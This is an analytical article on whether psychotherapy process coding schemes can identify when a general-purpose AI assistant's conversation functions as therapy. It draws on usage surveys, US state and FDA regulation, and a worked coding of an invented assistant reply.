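# Measuring When an AI Assistant's Conversation Functions as a Therapeutic Intervention

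## Psychotherapy process coding and the assistants it is applied to

Psychotherapy process coding is a research method for turning therapy talk into data. Trained raters go through the recording or transcript of a session and give each stretch of talk a category or a score, following a manual, called a process coding scheme, that fixes the categories in advance. Some schemes cover the client's side of the conversation and others the therapist's. With some therapist schemes, raters only note which techniques occur, while with others they also judge how well the therapist carries them out. The method dates back to at least 1962, when the psychologist Eugene Gendlin published a manual for his Experiencing Scale, one of the best-known schemes.

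Gendlin had in mind a client talking to a therapist. Researchers now also apply schemes of this kind to general-purpose assistants, which are AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that companies offer for tasks as different as fixing code and planning a meal. Nobody appoints these systems as therapists, but people tell them about sleepless nights and failing marriages, and the replies often resemble what a therapist might say. This raises the measurement questions of whether a coding scheme can identify the conversations in which an assistant does a therapist's work, and what the resulting scores would mean. Whether anyone should use an assistant in this way is a separate question.

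### Process and outcome

Process research examines what happens in therapy sessions, such as how often a therapist questions a client's gloomy predictions. Outcome research examines whether clients' symptoms or functioning improve, for example whether a client's depression score has fallen by the end of treatment. Researchers measure outcomes apart from the conversation, typically with a questionnaire before and after treatment. Process findings don't establish outcomes, or the reverse, because a therapist can use textbook technique without making the client any less unhappy, and a client can recover for reasons outside therapy, such as a change of job.

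Much of the interest in process research comes from the hope of finding out which things in a session go along with recovery. With the Experiencing Scale, raters judge how deeply a client engages with her own feelings, on seven steps from impersonal, detached talk at 1 to confident, integrated emotional insight at 7. *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale* (Yim, Muran and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) in which deeper experiencing went with better outcomes, at a correlation of –.19. The correlation is presumably negative because the outcome questionnaires count symptoms, so lower scores are better. Squaring it gives about 0.04, so differences in experiencing account for roughly 4% of the variation in outcomes. The link is real but too weak for anyone to tell with confidence from a single client's experiencing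 score whether that client got better.

A further complication with assistants is that many users have other help. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 276 members of the Belgian public and 73 psychology students, all of whom had used AI chatbots for their mental health. More than three quarters of the first group and more than half of the second were in psychological treatment or had been. If one of them feels better after a month of chats, the transcripts cannot show whether the chats contributed.

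### How raters code a session

Researchers divide the transcript of a recorded session into coding units, each of which receives one code or score. A unit may be a single utterance, a turn (everything one speaker says before the other replies), a longer segment or the whole session. Raters then use the manual to code or score each unit.

Yim and colleagues wrote out the Experiencing Scale's detailed procedure as instructions for ChatGPT, which they were testing as a rater. Human raters follow much the same procedure. The rater leaves out the therapist's words, because the scale concerns only the client, and scores each client utterance in a segment from 1 to 7, skipping fillers such as "OK" and "uhm". The segment then gets two scores, the mode (the most common level) and the peak (the highest). If a client's utterances score 2, 2, 3, 2 and 4, the mode is 2 and the peak is 4. The mode reflects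 that the client was fairly detached for most of the segment, but only the peak shows that she came some way towards her feelings at least once. A reader who sees just one of the scores will therefore get a different picture of the session.

Coding manuals leave room for judgement, so raters practise on material that experts have already scored until their scores are close to the experts'. After this training, one rater codes the study material and a second independently codes a sample of it. Researchers use the two sets of codes to calculate reliability, which is how far the raters agree beyond what chance would produce. They correct for chance because two raters who put nearly everything into the most common category will agree most of the time, even if neither has read closely.

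Raters of the Experiencing Scale typically need 20 or more hours of training to become reliable, as Yim and colleagues report from the scale's manual, and then about two hours to code a 50-minute session. A modest study of 100 sessions, with a second rater coding a fifth of them, would need 240 hours of coding and at least 40 hours to train the two raters. That is at least seven full working weeks before analysis begins. Despite training, raters' standards can shift gradually during a project, a problem known as observer drift, and raters also get tired and have biases.

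Conversations with an assistant take less work to prepare than spoken sessions, since about nine in ten of the Belgian users only ever typed and typed text needs no transcribing. Raters still have to read the conversations, though. In both Belgian groups, mental health conversations most often lasted 5 to 15 minutes. At the Experiencing Scale's rate, a rater would need 24 minutes for a ten-minute conversation, 400 hours for a thousand of them, and about 200 years of full-time work for a million. That rate comes from spoken sessions and may well be wrong for typed text, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor before a team of humans could read a million conversations.

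This is why researchers are interested in automated coders, programs that assign the codes in place of a human rater. In a review of the recent literature, *Automated systems for coding psychotherapeutic discourse*, Latynov and Vlasova (2026) sort the attempts into three approaches. In the oldest, experts choose the features of language that a program uses to learn to distinguish the categories. In the second, researchers describe the task to a large language model in a prompt, as Yim and colleagues did. In the third, they further train an existing model on sessions that humans have coded.

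### How many people turn to assistants for support

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, published a *Science & Tech Spotlight* on AI chatbots and mental health on 20 November 2026. GAO wrote that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. The figure matches the result of a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people of that age, published in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). In that survey, 19.2% said they had ever turned to a chatbot for mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of those, 42.8% did so at least monthly, and 63.3% had told nobody. A year earlier, the same team had found 13.1% using a slightly different wording.

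Estimates of adult use depend heavily on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share for support or advice at 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over. A month later, KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, published a higher figure for all adults, finding that 16% had turned to AI in the past year for information about their mental health. The wording may explain much of the gap. Someone who looks up the side effects of an antidepressant would count in KFF's survey but probably not in Pew's.

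A broader definition gives a still higher figure. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, classed 27% of internet-using US adults as people who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Of this group, 66% said they had used AI for entertainment in the past six months, but only 32% said they had discussed feelings with it, and 45% described the AI as just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator. This means about 9% of internet-using adults (32% of 27%) discuss their feelings with an AI, which is close to Pew's 10%. The two surveys differ in other ways, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that headline figures differ largely because they count different things.

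Some researchers also count only people who already use AI, which raises the share further. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, November 2026), a news report, describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. Bernaerts and colleagues cite a review with estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users and an overall estimate of about 27%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain such a wide range, and Bernaerts and colleagues reasonably ask for a clear definition of mental health support.

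Even the lowest of the national figures, applied to the adult population of the United States, comes to many millions of people, and that matters more here than the exact share. But a survey can only record what people remember and how they label it. McBain and colleagues note that their figure of 19.2% is close to the share of young people who receive counselling from a professional, 19.8%, but that the two are not equivalent, because counselling is formal clinical care and their own question covers a much wider range of exchanges. They did not ask about diagnoses or assess the quality of the chatbots' responses. Little is known about the conversations themselves, and Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, observes that much of this knowledge comes from short-term studies or company disclosures.

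### What a therapy session has and a chat lacks

Latynov and Vlasova report that researchers use automated coding to study how therapy unfolds, to assess and train therapists, and to relate what people say in sessions to outcome and to the therapeutic alliance, the working partnership between therapist and client. In all of these uses, the raters, human or automated, start from material that everyone already agrees is therapy. The client has made an appointment with a professional therapist, and there is usually a diagnosis, or at least a stated problem, and a plan for treating it. Raters use the coding manual to judge what kind of therapy this is, or how good it is, without having to decide whether it is therapy.

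With a general-purpose assistant, that question comes first, and the usual signs are missing. A person may open the same window she used an hour earlier for a spreadsheet. In the Belgian survey, 38% of the general group said one reason they used a chatbot for their mental health was that they use it for everything. Some of them wanted what the researchers call an empathic sounding board, while others had questions about medication or symptoms, and one person may want both within ten minutes.

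Official labels do not help either. GAO separates general-purpose chatbots from purpose-built ones, which developers design for a specific task such as teaching people about mental health or supporting them between appointments. This distinction is clear enough for products but much less useful for conversations. For example, GAO says a purpose-built chatbot may offer instructions for breathing exercises, but any general-purpose assistant will also give those on request. As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised a chatbot of either kind for mental health care, so there was no approved treatment to compare a transcript with.

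The following invented exchange illustrates the difficulty. A user writes to a general-purpose assistant, "I've been awake since 3. I'm going to ruin tomorrow's presentation, I always do." The assistant replies, "That sounds exhausting. You expect it to go badly because past ones felt that way. What happened last time? Try listing the evidence for and against 'I always ruin it', then breathe out slowly for six counts."

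The reply has four sentences and at least five possible therapeutic acts. A therapeutic act is something an utterance does that raters would recognise from a coding scheme as a therapist's technique. The reply expresses sympathy, explains where the fear comes from, asks about the past, suggests an exercise in weighing the evidence for a belief, and gives an instruction to breathe slowly. A therapist might do any of these, but so might a public-speaking coach or a level-headed friend. The result will also depend on the coding unit. A rater who gives the whole turn one code must decide which of the five acts matters most, while a rater who codes each sentence still has to deal with two instructions in the last one.

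Parts of the reply are odd as therapy. The user said only that she always ruins presentations, not how past ones had felt, so the explanation in the second sentence is the assistant's own. The assistant also asks about last time but starts the exercise before she can answer, whereas a therapist meeting her in person could have waited.

The user's message does not ask for advice, let alone treatment. She may have an anxiety disorder, or she may be having a bad week. If her next message is about the font on the fourth slide, most of the conversation will be about slides. If she closes the window, the log will not show whether she made the list or got back to sleep.

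## What makes a conversation a therapeutic intervention

The reply to the woman who could not sleep did several things a therapist might do. People use "therapeutic intervention" to mean at least four things, and whether the exchange was one depends on which meaning they use.

Some people define a therapeutic intervention by its acts, so an exchange counts if the assistant does what therapists do, such as reflecting a feeling or testing a belief. Others define it by purpose, and would count an exchange if it is meant to treat or relieve a mental health problem. Purpose is hard to establish, since a company can advertise one purpose while having another, and the user may want something else again. A third criterion is the relationship, or role. A therapist takes someone on as a client, answers for the quality of the care and usually holds a licence, and none of this need show in any single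 sentence of the session. The fourth criterion, which users presumably care about most, is the effect on the person, such as whether she slept or is less afraid of the next presentation.

One well-known professional definition combines several of these. In a 2012 resolution, the American Psychological Association adopted a definition by the psychologist John Norcross. It defines psychotherapy, roughly, as the informed and deliberate use of clinical methods and ways of relating to people, drawn from psychological principles, to help them change how they act, think or feel in directions they want. This includes the therapist's acts, their purpose and the relationship, but not the effect, since the therapist must aim at change but need not achieve it. That seems right, because if therapy had to work to count as therapy, it could never fail, and researchers could not study whether it works.

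### How state laws draw the line

Legislators need a sharper boundary than that, because a company has to know whether a ban applies to it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, defines therapeutic communication as an exchange of any kind, with or without words, that takes place in "a clinical or professional setting" and aims to "diagnose, treat, or address" someone's mental, emotional or behavioural health concerns. Its five examples resemble entries in a coding manual. They include reflecting clients' thoughts, offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to people in distress, and giving feedback on behaviour. But these acts count only when they have the required aim and setting, and a user's bedroom is not a clinical setting, whatever the assistant writes.

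The legislators used this definition to limit what licensed professionals may hand over to AI. Their ban on everyone else covers "therapy or psychotherapy services", which they define as "services provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health" or behavioural health. Nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" such services to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them. The act therefore defines therapy by its purpose but restricts who may provide it by their role. Some of the exemptions also depend on role. Religious counselling is exempt, for example, so if a pastor and an unlicensed coach gave a grieving man much the same comfort, only the coach would have to consider whether the act prohibits it.

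The act does not mention general-purpose assistants, so it is unclear whether the ban covers them. If the ban depends on the purpose for which the company offers the product, an assistant sold for any task is probably not covered. But if it depends on the purpose of a particular reply, an assistant that takes an anxious user through a therapy worksheet is arguably providing a service to improve her mental health. The company could appeal to the exemption for public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services", although a system that answers each user individually is quite different from a self-help book. The state's licensing department can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

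Illinois law bars licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", so a therapist who used an automated coder to score clients' feelings in sessions might break it.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has two main rules for AI companies. The first bars a company from stating or implying that its system can provide professional mental or behavioural health care, or that it is a therapist, counsellor or doctor, and from knowingly programming the system to make such claims. This rule applies to all AI systems offered in the state, including general-purpose assistants. The word "knowingly" probably protects a company whose assistant once calls itself a counsellor unprompted.

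Nevada's second rule covers what a system is built to do. A company may not offer a system "specifically programmed to provide a service or experience" that would "constitute the practice of professional mental or behavioral health care" if a human being provided it. One way to apply this test is to imagine an unlicensed neighbour typing the assistant's replies and ask whether the neighbour would be practising. The answer depends on purpose and role, because Nevada defines professional care as services relating to "diagnosis, treatment or prevention of mental illnesses or emotional or behavioral disorders" of a kind that providers typically give within their authorised scope. "Specifically programmed" adds a further condition about purpose. An assistant that picked up cognitive therapy from its training data, along with many unrelated subjects, hardly seems specifically programmed to provide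 it. If its maker also deliberately trained it to help distressed users, lawyers could argue either way.

Of the 2026 laws, Rhode Island's is closest to the Illinois model. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) defines administrative support as "tasks performed to assist a licensed professional or provider" in delivering therapy, so long as they "do not involve therapeutic communication". Whether a task qualifies therefore depends on both the role of the person it assists and the acts it includes. The law took effect on 22 June, according to the law firm alert *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (Nixon Peabody, 2026). Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, describes its structure as copied almost word for word from Illinois's, including the ban on offering therapy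 through AI without a licensed professional. If so, general-purpose assistants are in the same uncertain position in both states.

Tennessee's law, in force since July 2026, is much simpler. Moen reports that it bans claims, in advertising or elsewhere, that an AI is a qualified mental health professional or is "able to act as" one. Because the law covers only how an AI is presented, an assistant could take a user through a complete course of cognitive therapy without its maker breaking this law, provided that nobody presented the assistant as a professional.

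Published lists of the states with such laws disagree. In late October 2026 Moen, writing for an app company, listed Illinois, Nevada, Utah, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. About two weeks later, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) left out Utah and added Colorado and Maine. Utah's absence makes sense because the state permits mental health chatbots on certain conditions, such as telling users that they are talking to an AI. The lists may differ on Colorado because of how its law is classified. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) places it among twelve states with companion chatbot laws, a separate group that covers disclosure, minors and crises. Maine is not in that group or on Moen's list, and Moen may have left it out because the list included only laws with text on an official source.

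Moen and Ruder agree on the remaining five states: Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. However, "ban" is too strong a word for Tennessee's rule, which is about advertising. *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reports that a California bill would have let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. Moen records that the bill was vetoed and that no federal statute exists.

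### Intended use in medical device law

Federal regulators also start from a product's purpose. Under the law that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies, a product can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Software intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to a disease or condition. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for outside advisers, sets out these rules and applies them to products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, including those intended to improve patients' access to professionals.

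In *FDA Perspective*, FDA official Guerrieri (2025) illustrated the boundaries with three hypothetical apps. The first sends daily motivational tips for reducing stress and is not a device. The second offers a "Skill of the Day" to patients with diagnosed anxiety, and the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against such apps. The third provides computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders alongside a clinician's treatment, and the FDA applies full oversight to it. A slow-breathing exercise could appear in any of the three, so a rater who saw only the exercise could not tell which app it came from.

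A general-purpose assistant with no stated medical use mostly falls outside this test. When the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss AI devices for mental health, its chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. But the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that speakers repeatedly raised them. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a grey area of products that companies market as something else but people use for their mental health. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research organisation, called the distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices flawed, because the categories overlap and a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a support app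 called Ash, disagreed and argued that wellness products of this kind can remain low-risk under the existing rules.

Zuckerman's point is harder to answer for assistants. A company sets a product's intended use before anyone uses it, but a conversation can move from help with slides to panic in two messages. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members discussing a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression warned against letting a product's function shift away from its intended use and asked for precise definitions to separate therapy from wellness. One speaker, the clinical researcher Patricia Arean, suggested borrowing from clinical credentialing by reviewing transcripts or simulated conversations, which would include what the chatbot does in the assessment.

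In August 2026, the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the agency states is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper defines a generative AI device as a device, in the existing legal sense, that depends on generative AI. The paper therefore does not settle which products are devices, and a developer must already know that a product is one before the paper is useful. Covington, another law firm, identifies the same gap in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) and expects that formal policy could take months or years.

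For products that do count as devices, the paper moves partway towards the acts criterion. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes the two scales in the paper's risk framework. One is for how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The other is for what the software does, from giving information without directing anyone, through directing an action, to acting with or without supervision. The FDA would thus use a product's purpose to decide whether to regulate it, and what the product does to help decide how strictly.

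The agency took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported after the paper came out that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them but none with generative AI, and that it did not oversee commercial chatbots. The agency has guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices on its list for the current fiscal year. An FDA pilot scheme includes Limbic, a company whose AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. An exercise can therefore fall under FDA oversight when Limbic's agent leads it, even though the same exercise led by ChatGPT would not.

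### Can a coding scheme settle the matter?

All these laws were easier to write around purpose and role than around what happens in millions of private conversations. Process coding suggests another approach, which is to read the conversations and count what is in them. Someone who thinks that this settles the matter might argue as follows:

1. Therapy consists of identifiable acts.
2. Coding schemes identify those acts.
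3. An assistant's text can perform them.
4. So a conversation with enough of them functions as therapy.

The argument is attractive because it requires no knowledge of licences or motives. Each step has some merit but needs revision.

Premise 1 fits how therapists are trained, but it leaves out parts of therapy. Manuals describe techniques one by one, and trainees practise them that way. Illinois legislators also listed acts when they defined therapeutic communication, but they added a setting and an intention because the same acts occur outside therapy. Priests console people, and good mechanics ask what happened last time. Therapy also involves things that no list of utterances includes, such as the therapist being there again the following week and being accountable if things go wrong. A defender of the premise can add silences, homework reviews and references to earlier sessions to the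 list, but it will still leave out the therapist's accountability for the client.

How much this matters depends on whether therapy is more like marrying a couple or comforting someone. A registrar who reads out the marriage formula at a rehearsal doesn't marry anyone, because the words have no force without the right occasion. But someone who soothes a crying child has comforted the child, whether or not they have a licence. Premise 1 is false if therapy is like marrying, and roughly true if it is like comforting. The word "functions" in the conclusion suggests that therapy is like comforting, since nobody would describe a licensed therapist at work as merely functioning as one. So the premise can be defended, but only as a claim about what happens inside the conversation.

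Premise 2 is plausible for therapy sessions, where trained raters can reach usable agreement. It is much less plausible elsewhere, because a category that is informative in a session may carry little information outside one. "What happened last time?" is coded as a question whether the subject is a panic attack or a failed software update. A scheme that requires a code for every turn will also assign one to every turn of a conversation about printers.

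Researchers could count only distinctive acts, such as getting someone to weigh the evidence for a harsh belief about herself. This would exclude the printer example, but a philosophy tutor also gets people to weigh the evidence for their beliefs. Researchers could also require that the act address the user's own distress. This is probably the right fix, but it changes the method. The rater must now judge what the conversation is about and, to some extent, what it is for, so the measure again depends partly on purpose.

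Raters judge a human therapist's empathic acts by the words used, not by what the therapist feels. If a bored therapist says "You felt he'd let you down", the rater records a reflection, and by the same rule the assistant's sentence is a reflection too. Premise 3 is therefore not defeated by the objection that software feels nothing and so cannot perform an empathic act. At the FDA committee's meeting, the military psychiatrist Anthony Becker noted that AI systems score high on measures such as empathy. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth reported that Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot trained on expert-written dialogues, brought strong improvements in depression, anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms in a randomised trial. Brooke Trainum, speaking later the same day, maintained that there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. Jacobson and Trainum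 disagree about whether the treatment works, but premise 3 requires only that the text can perform the acts.

This defence changes the meaning of "act", however, and the argument is valid only if the word means the same thing throughout. In premise 1, an act was part of what makes therapy therapy, such as a therapist grasping what a client feels and letting her know it. In the defence of premise 3, an act is only a sentence of the right form. If "act" has this second meaning throughout, premise 3 is safe, but few people would agree that therapy consists of sentences of the right form. If it has the first meaning, premise 1 is plausible, but premise 3 is in dispute again. A defender's best option is a meaning in between, such as a sentence of the right form that also fits what the user has said, which raters can check. The reply to the sleepless woman would partly fail this check, because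 the assistant attributed her fear to a history she had never mentioned.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion needs a threshold for "enough". A single turn that helps a man see that his boss's silence need not mean he is losing his job looks more like therapy than ten turns of "that sounds hard", even though the ten turns contain more acts. Researchers could ask clinicians to sort a few hundred conversations and then choose the cut-off that best reproduces the sorting. But the clinicians would consider more than the acts, such as what the man came for and whether he did anything with the suggestion. The score would then be a useful proxy for their judgement, but it could not show that they were right.

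Whether a conversation functions as a therapeutic intervention also depends on how the user responds, since an assistant may offer an exercise that the user ignores. The transcript can partly settle this because it includes the user's turns. If the user types out the evidence for and against "I always ruin it", the user has done the exercise. Whether it helped is a separate question that process scores leave largely open, even in human therapy.

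A conversation resembles therapy in its process if the assistant repeatedly uses distinctive therapeutic techniques on the user's own distress, in a way that fits what she has said, and she engages with them. Coding schemes can provide evidence of this resemblance, but they cannot show whether the assistant is licensed, why it responded as it did, or whether the user recovered.

### Five hard cases

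The differences between the criteria are clearest in cases where ordinary judgement is fairly firm on some points but not on others. One of the cases below involves a thought record, a standard worksheet in cognitive therapy. The person writes down a situation, the upsetting thought it set off, the evidence for and against the thought, and a more balanced alternative.

| Case | Acts | Purpose | Role | Effect |
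|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend who listens well | Many | Comfort | Friend | Often some relief |
| An assistant that says it is no therapist, then guides a thought record | Many, and distinctive | Denied in words, apparent in the exercise | No appointment or licence, but it behaves like a therapist | Unknown |
| A novelist who asks for a therapy scene | Only depicted | Fiction | Writing aid | None expected |
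| A crisis referral | Few | Getting the person to help | Go-between | Possibly very large |
| A chat that relieves distress by fixing a tax form | Hardly any | Tax | Tax helper | Relief |

Raters might well mistake a transcript of an evening with a good friend for a counselling session if the names were removed, yet hardly anyone would call that evening a therapeutic intervention. Anyone who counts the assistant's conversation as an intervention on the basis of its acts alone must either count the friend's as well or explain the difference. There are sensible explanations, such as that the assistant is a commercial product and talks to millions of people. But these are facts about the assistant's role and its maker, which no coding scheme for utterances will record.

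In the thought record example, the disclaimer would help the company under Tennessee's law and Nevada's rule on representations, and perhaps with the self-help exemption in Illinois. It does much less to change what the assistant does next. Someone who says he is not giving legal advice and then drafts his neighbour's will has still drafted a will. Raters can try to measure the role an assistant plays separately from the role it claims, and in this example the two plainly differ.

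A rater who saw only the assistant's half of the novelist's conversation would think it was a textbook therapy session. Reading the user's request would correct that mistake, at least when the novelist is honest. But someone who wants therapy for themselves can also ask for a scene in which a kind therapist talks to a woman who is awake at three in the morning before a presentation, and a rater can't tell from the transcript whether there is a novel.

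Official sources treat crisis referrals differently. Illinois lists finding "external resources or referrals" among the tasks that AI may do for a licensed professional because they involve no therapeutic communication. The FDA's working definition for its 2025 meeting included products that improve patients' access to professionals, so a referral could be part of what makes something a mental health device. The companion chatbot laws that Moen describes, including California's, require a protocol for referring users to crisis services when they express suicidal thoughts. A two-line message with a phone number may do more good than an hour of skilful reflection, and a count of therapeutic acts would not capture that.

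A conversation's effect on the user is not enough to make it a therapeutic intervention. In the tax form example, the user arrives in a panic about a penalty, leaves relieved once the form is corrected, and may sleep properly for the first time in a week. A pay rise could bring similar relief, but it would not be therapy. An anxiety questionnaire could record the user's improvement without showing that the corrected form caused it.

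Transcripts are much more useful for judging some of the four criteria than others. They are best for acts, provided that raters see both sides of the conversation. They show purpose only when someone states it or makes it obvious, and they leave out the company's advertising and training methods, on which much of the law depends. For role, a rater can see an assistant setting homework or asking how last week went, but not whether any clinician is responsible for the user. Effect is the hardest to determine, because a user may type "thanks, I feel better" either because she does or because she wants to be polite and end the conversation.

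## Classifying what each assistant turn does

Psychologists have several manuals for labelling the acts in a transcript. With the simplest, called descriptive schemes, raters label each act without judging how well the speaker performs it. The main ones predate today's AI assistants and were designed for one person talking to another, usually aloud.

### Three schemes and their coding units

In *Describing Talk*, Stiles (1992) divides everything one person says to another into eight "verbal response modes". A coder identifies the mode of an utterance by asking whose experience it concerns, whether the speaker has to presume to know what the other person feels, thinks or ought to do, and whose viewpoint the speaker takes. A therapist who says "You were frightened by his threats" is presuming to know the client's experience and describing it from the client's viewpoint, so the utterance is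 a reflection. "You are exaggerating its importance" is an interpretation because the therapist again presumes to know the client's experience but describes it from the therapist's own viewpoint. A therapist who asks "How important is this to you?" presumes nothing about the client, so the utterance is a question. The other five modes are disclosure, advisement (telling someone what to do), edification (stating a fact), confirmation (comparing the two people's views) and acknowledgment ("mm-hm").

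Coders give every utterance two codes, one for its grammatical form and one for its intent, because the two often differ. "Sit down" is advisement in both form and intent, while "Would you sit down?" has the form of a question and the intent of advisement. EACH's *Taxonomy of Verbal Response Modes (VRMs)*, a short description of the scheme on the website of a healthcare communication association, gives the example of a patient who says "I went to the emergency room last week", which has the form of a disclosure but is intended to convey a fact.

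During the first year or two, Stiles reduced the coding unit from everything a speaker said without interruption to the sentence, and then to the utterance, which is roughly a clause. Stiles dropped the larger units because they often needed two codes.

The modes can describe any kind of conversation, so finding them in an assistant's reply does not distinguish it from a friend's. For example, *Discovering the Fabric of Supportive Conversations* applies them to 402 conversations between strangers, friends and romantic partners about everyday stress.

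The psychologist Clara Hill's list of helping skills is closer to what trainee therapists learn. It belongs to a model of therapy with three stages: exploration, insight and action. *Psychotherapy Process in the Exploration Stage* (Goates-Jones, 2004), a thesis that Hill supervised, describes a version with about 15 categories, including reflection of feelings, open question, interpretation, challenge, self-disclosure and direct guidance. Three coders watched each therapist turn on video, divided it into units and labeled each unit with one skill. They then chose the predominant skill for the whole turn, settling disagreements by discussion.

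Raters using the Multitheoretical List of Therapeutic Interventions (MULTI) judge how characteristic each of its 60 items was of an entire session. The items fall under eight orientations: psychodynamic, process-experiential, cognitive, interpersonal, behavioural, dialectical behavioural, person-centred, and factors common to all therapies.

Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *Move by Move*, worked with psychologists to condense just over half of the MULTI items into ten "moves" that coders can apply to single turns:

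- **Inquiry:** asking for information or detail.
- **Shared understanding:** reflecting, summarising or validating what the client said.
- **Interpretation:** offering an explanation the client has not given.
- **Challenge:** testing a belief or pointing out an inconsistency.
- **Psychoeducation:** explaining how something works in general, such as why avoidance keeps fear going.
- **Goal setting:** choosing what to work on.
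- **Action planning:** settling on a concrete next step.
- **Skill building:** teaching or practising a skill during the conversation.
- **Support for change:** strengthening the client's motivation or confidence.
- **Process alignment:** checking how the therapy itself is going.

Coders can give a turn several of these labels, and they use an eleventh for turns with no therapeutic function, such as "One sec, just pulling that up".

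### Coding the reply to the sleepless user

The invented reply to the woman who had been awake since 3 divides into six clauses. The table shows one reasonable way to code them using Hill's categories and the ten moves.

| Clause | Hill's skill | Move | Where coders could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds exhausting." | Reflection of feelings | Shared understanding | She mentioned no feeling, so the clause could be Hill's approval and reassurance |
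| "You expect it to go badly" | Restatement | Shared understanding | Hardly anywhere |
| "because past ones felt that way." | Interpretation | Interpretation | She did say "I always do", so this may only restate her |
| "What happened last time?" | Open question | Inquiry | It could be the start of a challenge to "always" |
| "Try listing the evidence for and against 'I always ruin it'," | Direct guidance | Challenge | It could be Hill's challenge, or the moves action planning or skill building |
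| "then breathe out slowly for six counts." | Direct guidance | Skill building | It is action planning if she is meant to do it later, in bed |

Two coders could classify the third clause differently without either misreading the transcript, because the schemes use different tests. Under Stiles's test, a coder considers whose viewpoint the clause takes. It is a reflection if the woman sees her fear as the result of past failures, and she may well see it that way. Under the rules for the moves, a coder considers whether the speaker has added a cause that the client never mentioned, and the assistant arguably has.

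The fifth clause is even harder to classify. Asking for evidence for and against a belief is one of the coding manual's examples of a challenge. But coders are also supposed to use the action planning code when a therapist tells someone to do something specific, unless the therapist is clearly introducing a skill or helping the client to practise it. Weighing evidence is a skill in cognitive therapy, so the correct code depends on whether the assistant intends to go through the list with her. Its next message might show this, but a coder who sees only earlier turns would not have it.

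Stiles's scheme codes both of the reply's instructions as advisement, the same code it gives "Sit down". It therefore does not distinguish the parts of the reply that most resemble cognitive therapy from an ordinary command.

### When the speaker is an assistant

After coding the clauses, coders have to combine the codes into a result for the whole turn. With Hill's system, a coder choosing the predominant skill would probably pick direct guidance, which accounts for two of the six clauses, and the result would omit the sympathy and the question. The moves allow several labels per turn, and the table contains five different ones. Yet the manual leads coders to expect one label for most turns, sometimes two and rarely three, and Baldo and colleagues' automated coder can assign at most three. One coder might keep shared understanding, inquiry and skill building while another keeps interpretation,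 inquiry and challenge, so they would agree only on inquiry.

These limits make sense for spoken therapy, where the human therapists in Baldo and colleagues' study averaged 1.17 moves per turn. But an assistant replies without interruption and can easily sympathise, explain, question and instruct in one paragraph. It is safest to code each clause and keep the whole sequence of codes. *Discovering the Fabric of Supportive Conversations* goes further by grouping coded utterances into recurring types of speaking turn. For assistants, a type such as "sympathy, then a list of suggestions" might be more informative than any single label.

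Some MULTI items make little sense for a single turn. One is about working with the client as a team, which a rater can judge after watching a full session, but a coder with one message can judge only whether it sounds cooperative. Another is about reviewing the client's progress in therapy, and in a first conversation there is no earlier therapy to review. A low score on such an item may therefore show only that the item did not apply.

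Grammar can also mislead coders, particularly because assistants often phrase suggestions as offers. "Would you like to try listing the evidence?" is a question in form, but its main function is to get the user to do an exercise. Coders who count question marks would overstate how often the assistant asks for information. Stiles's double coding records both form and function, and the rules for coding moves put function ahead of grammar.

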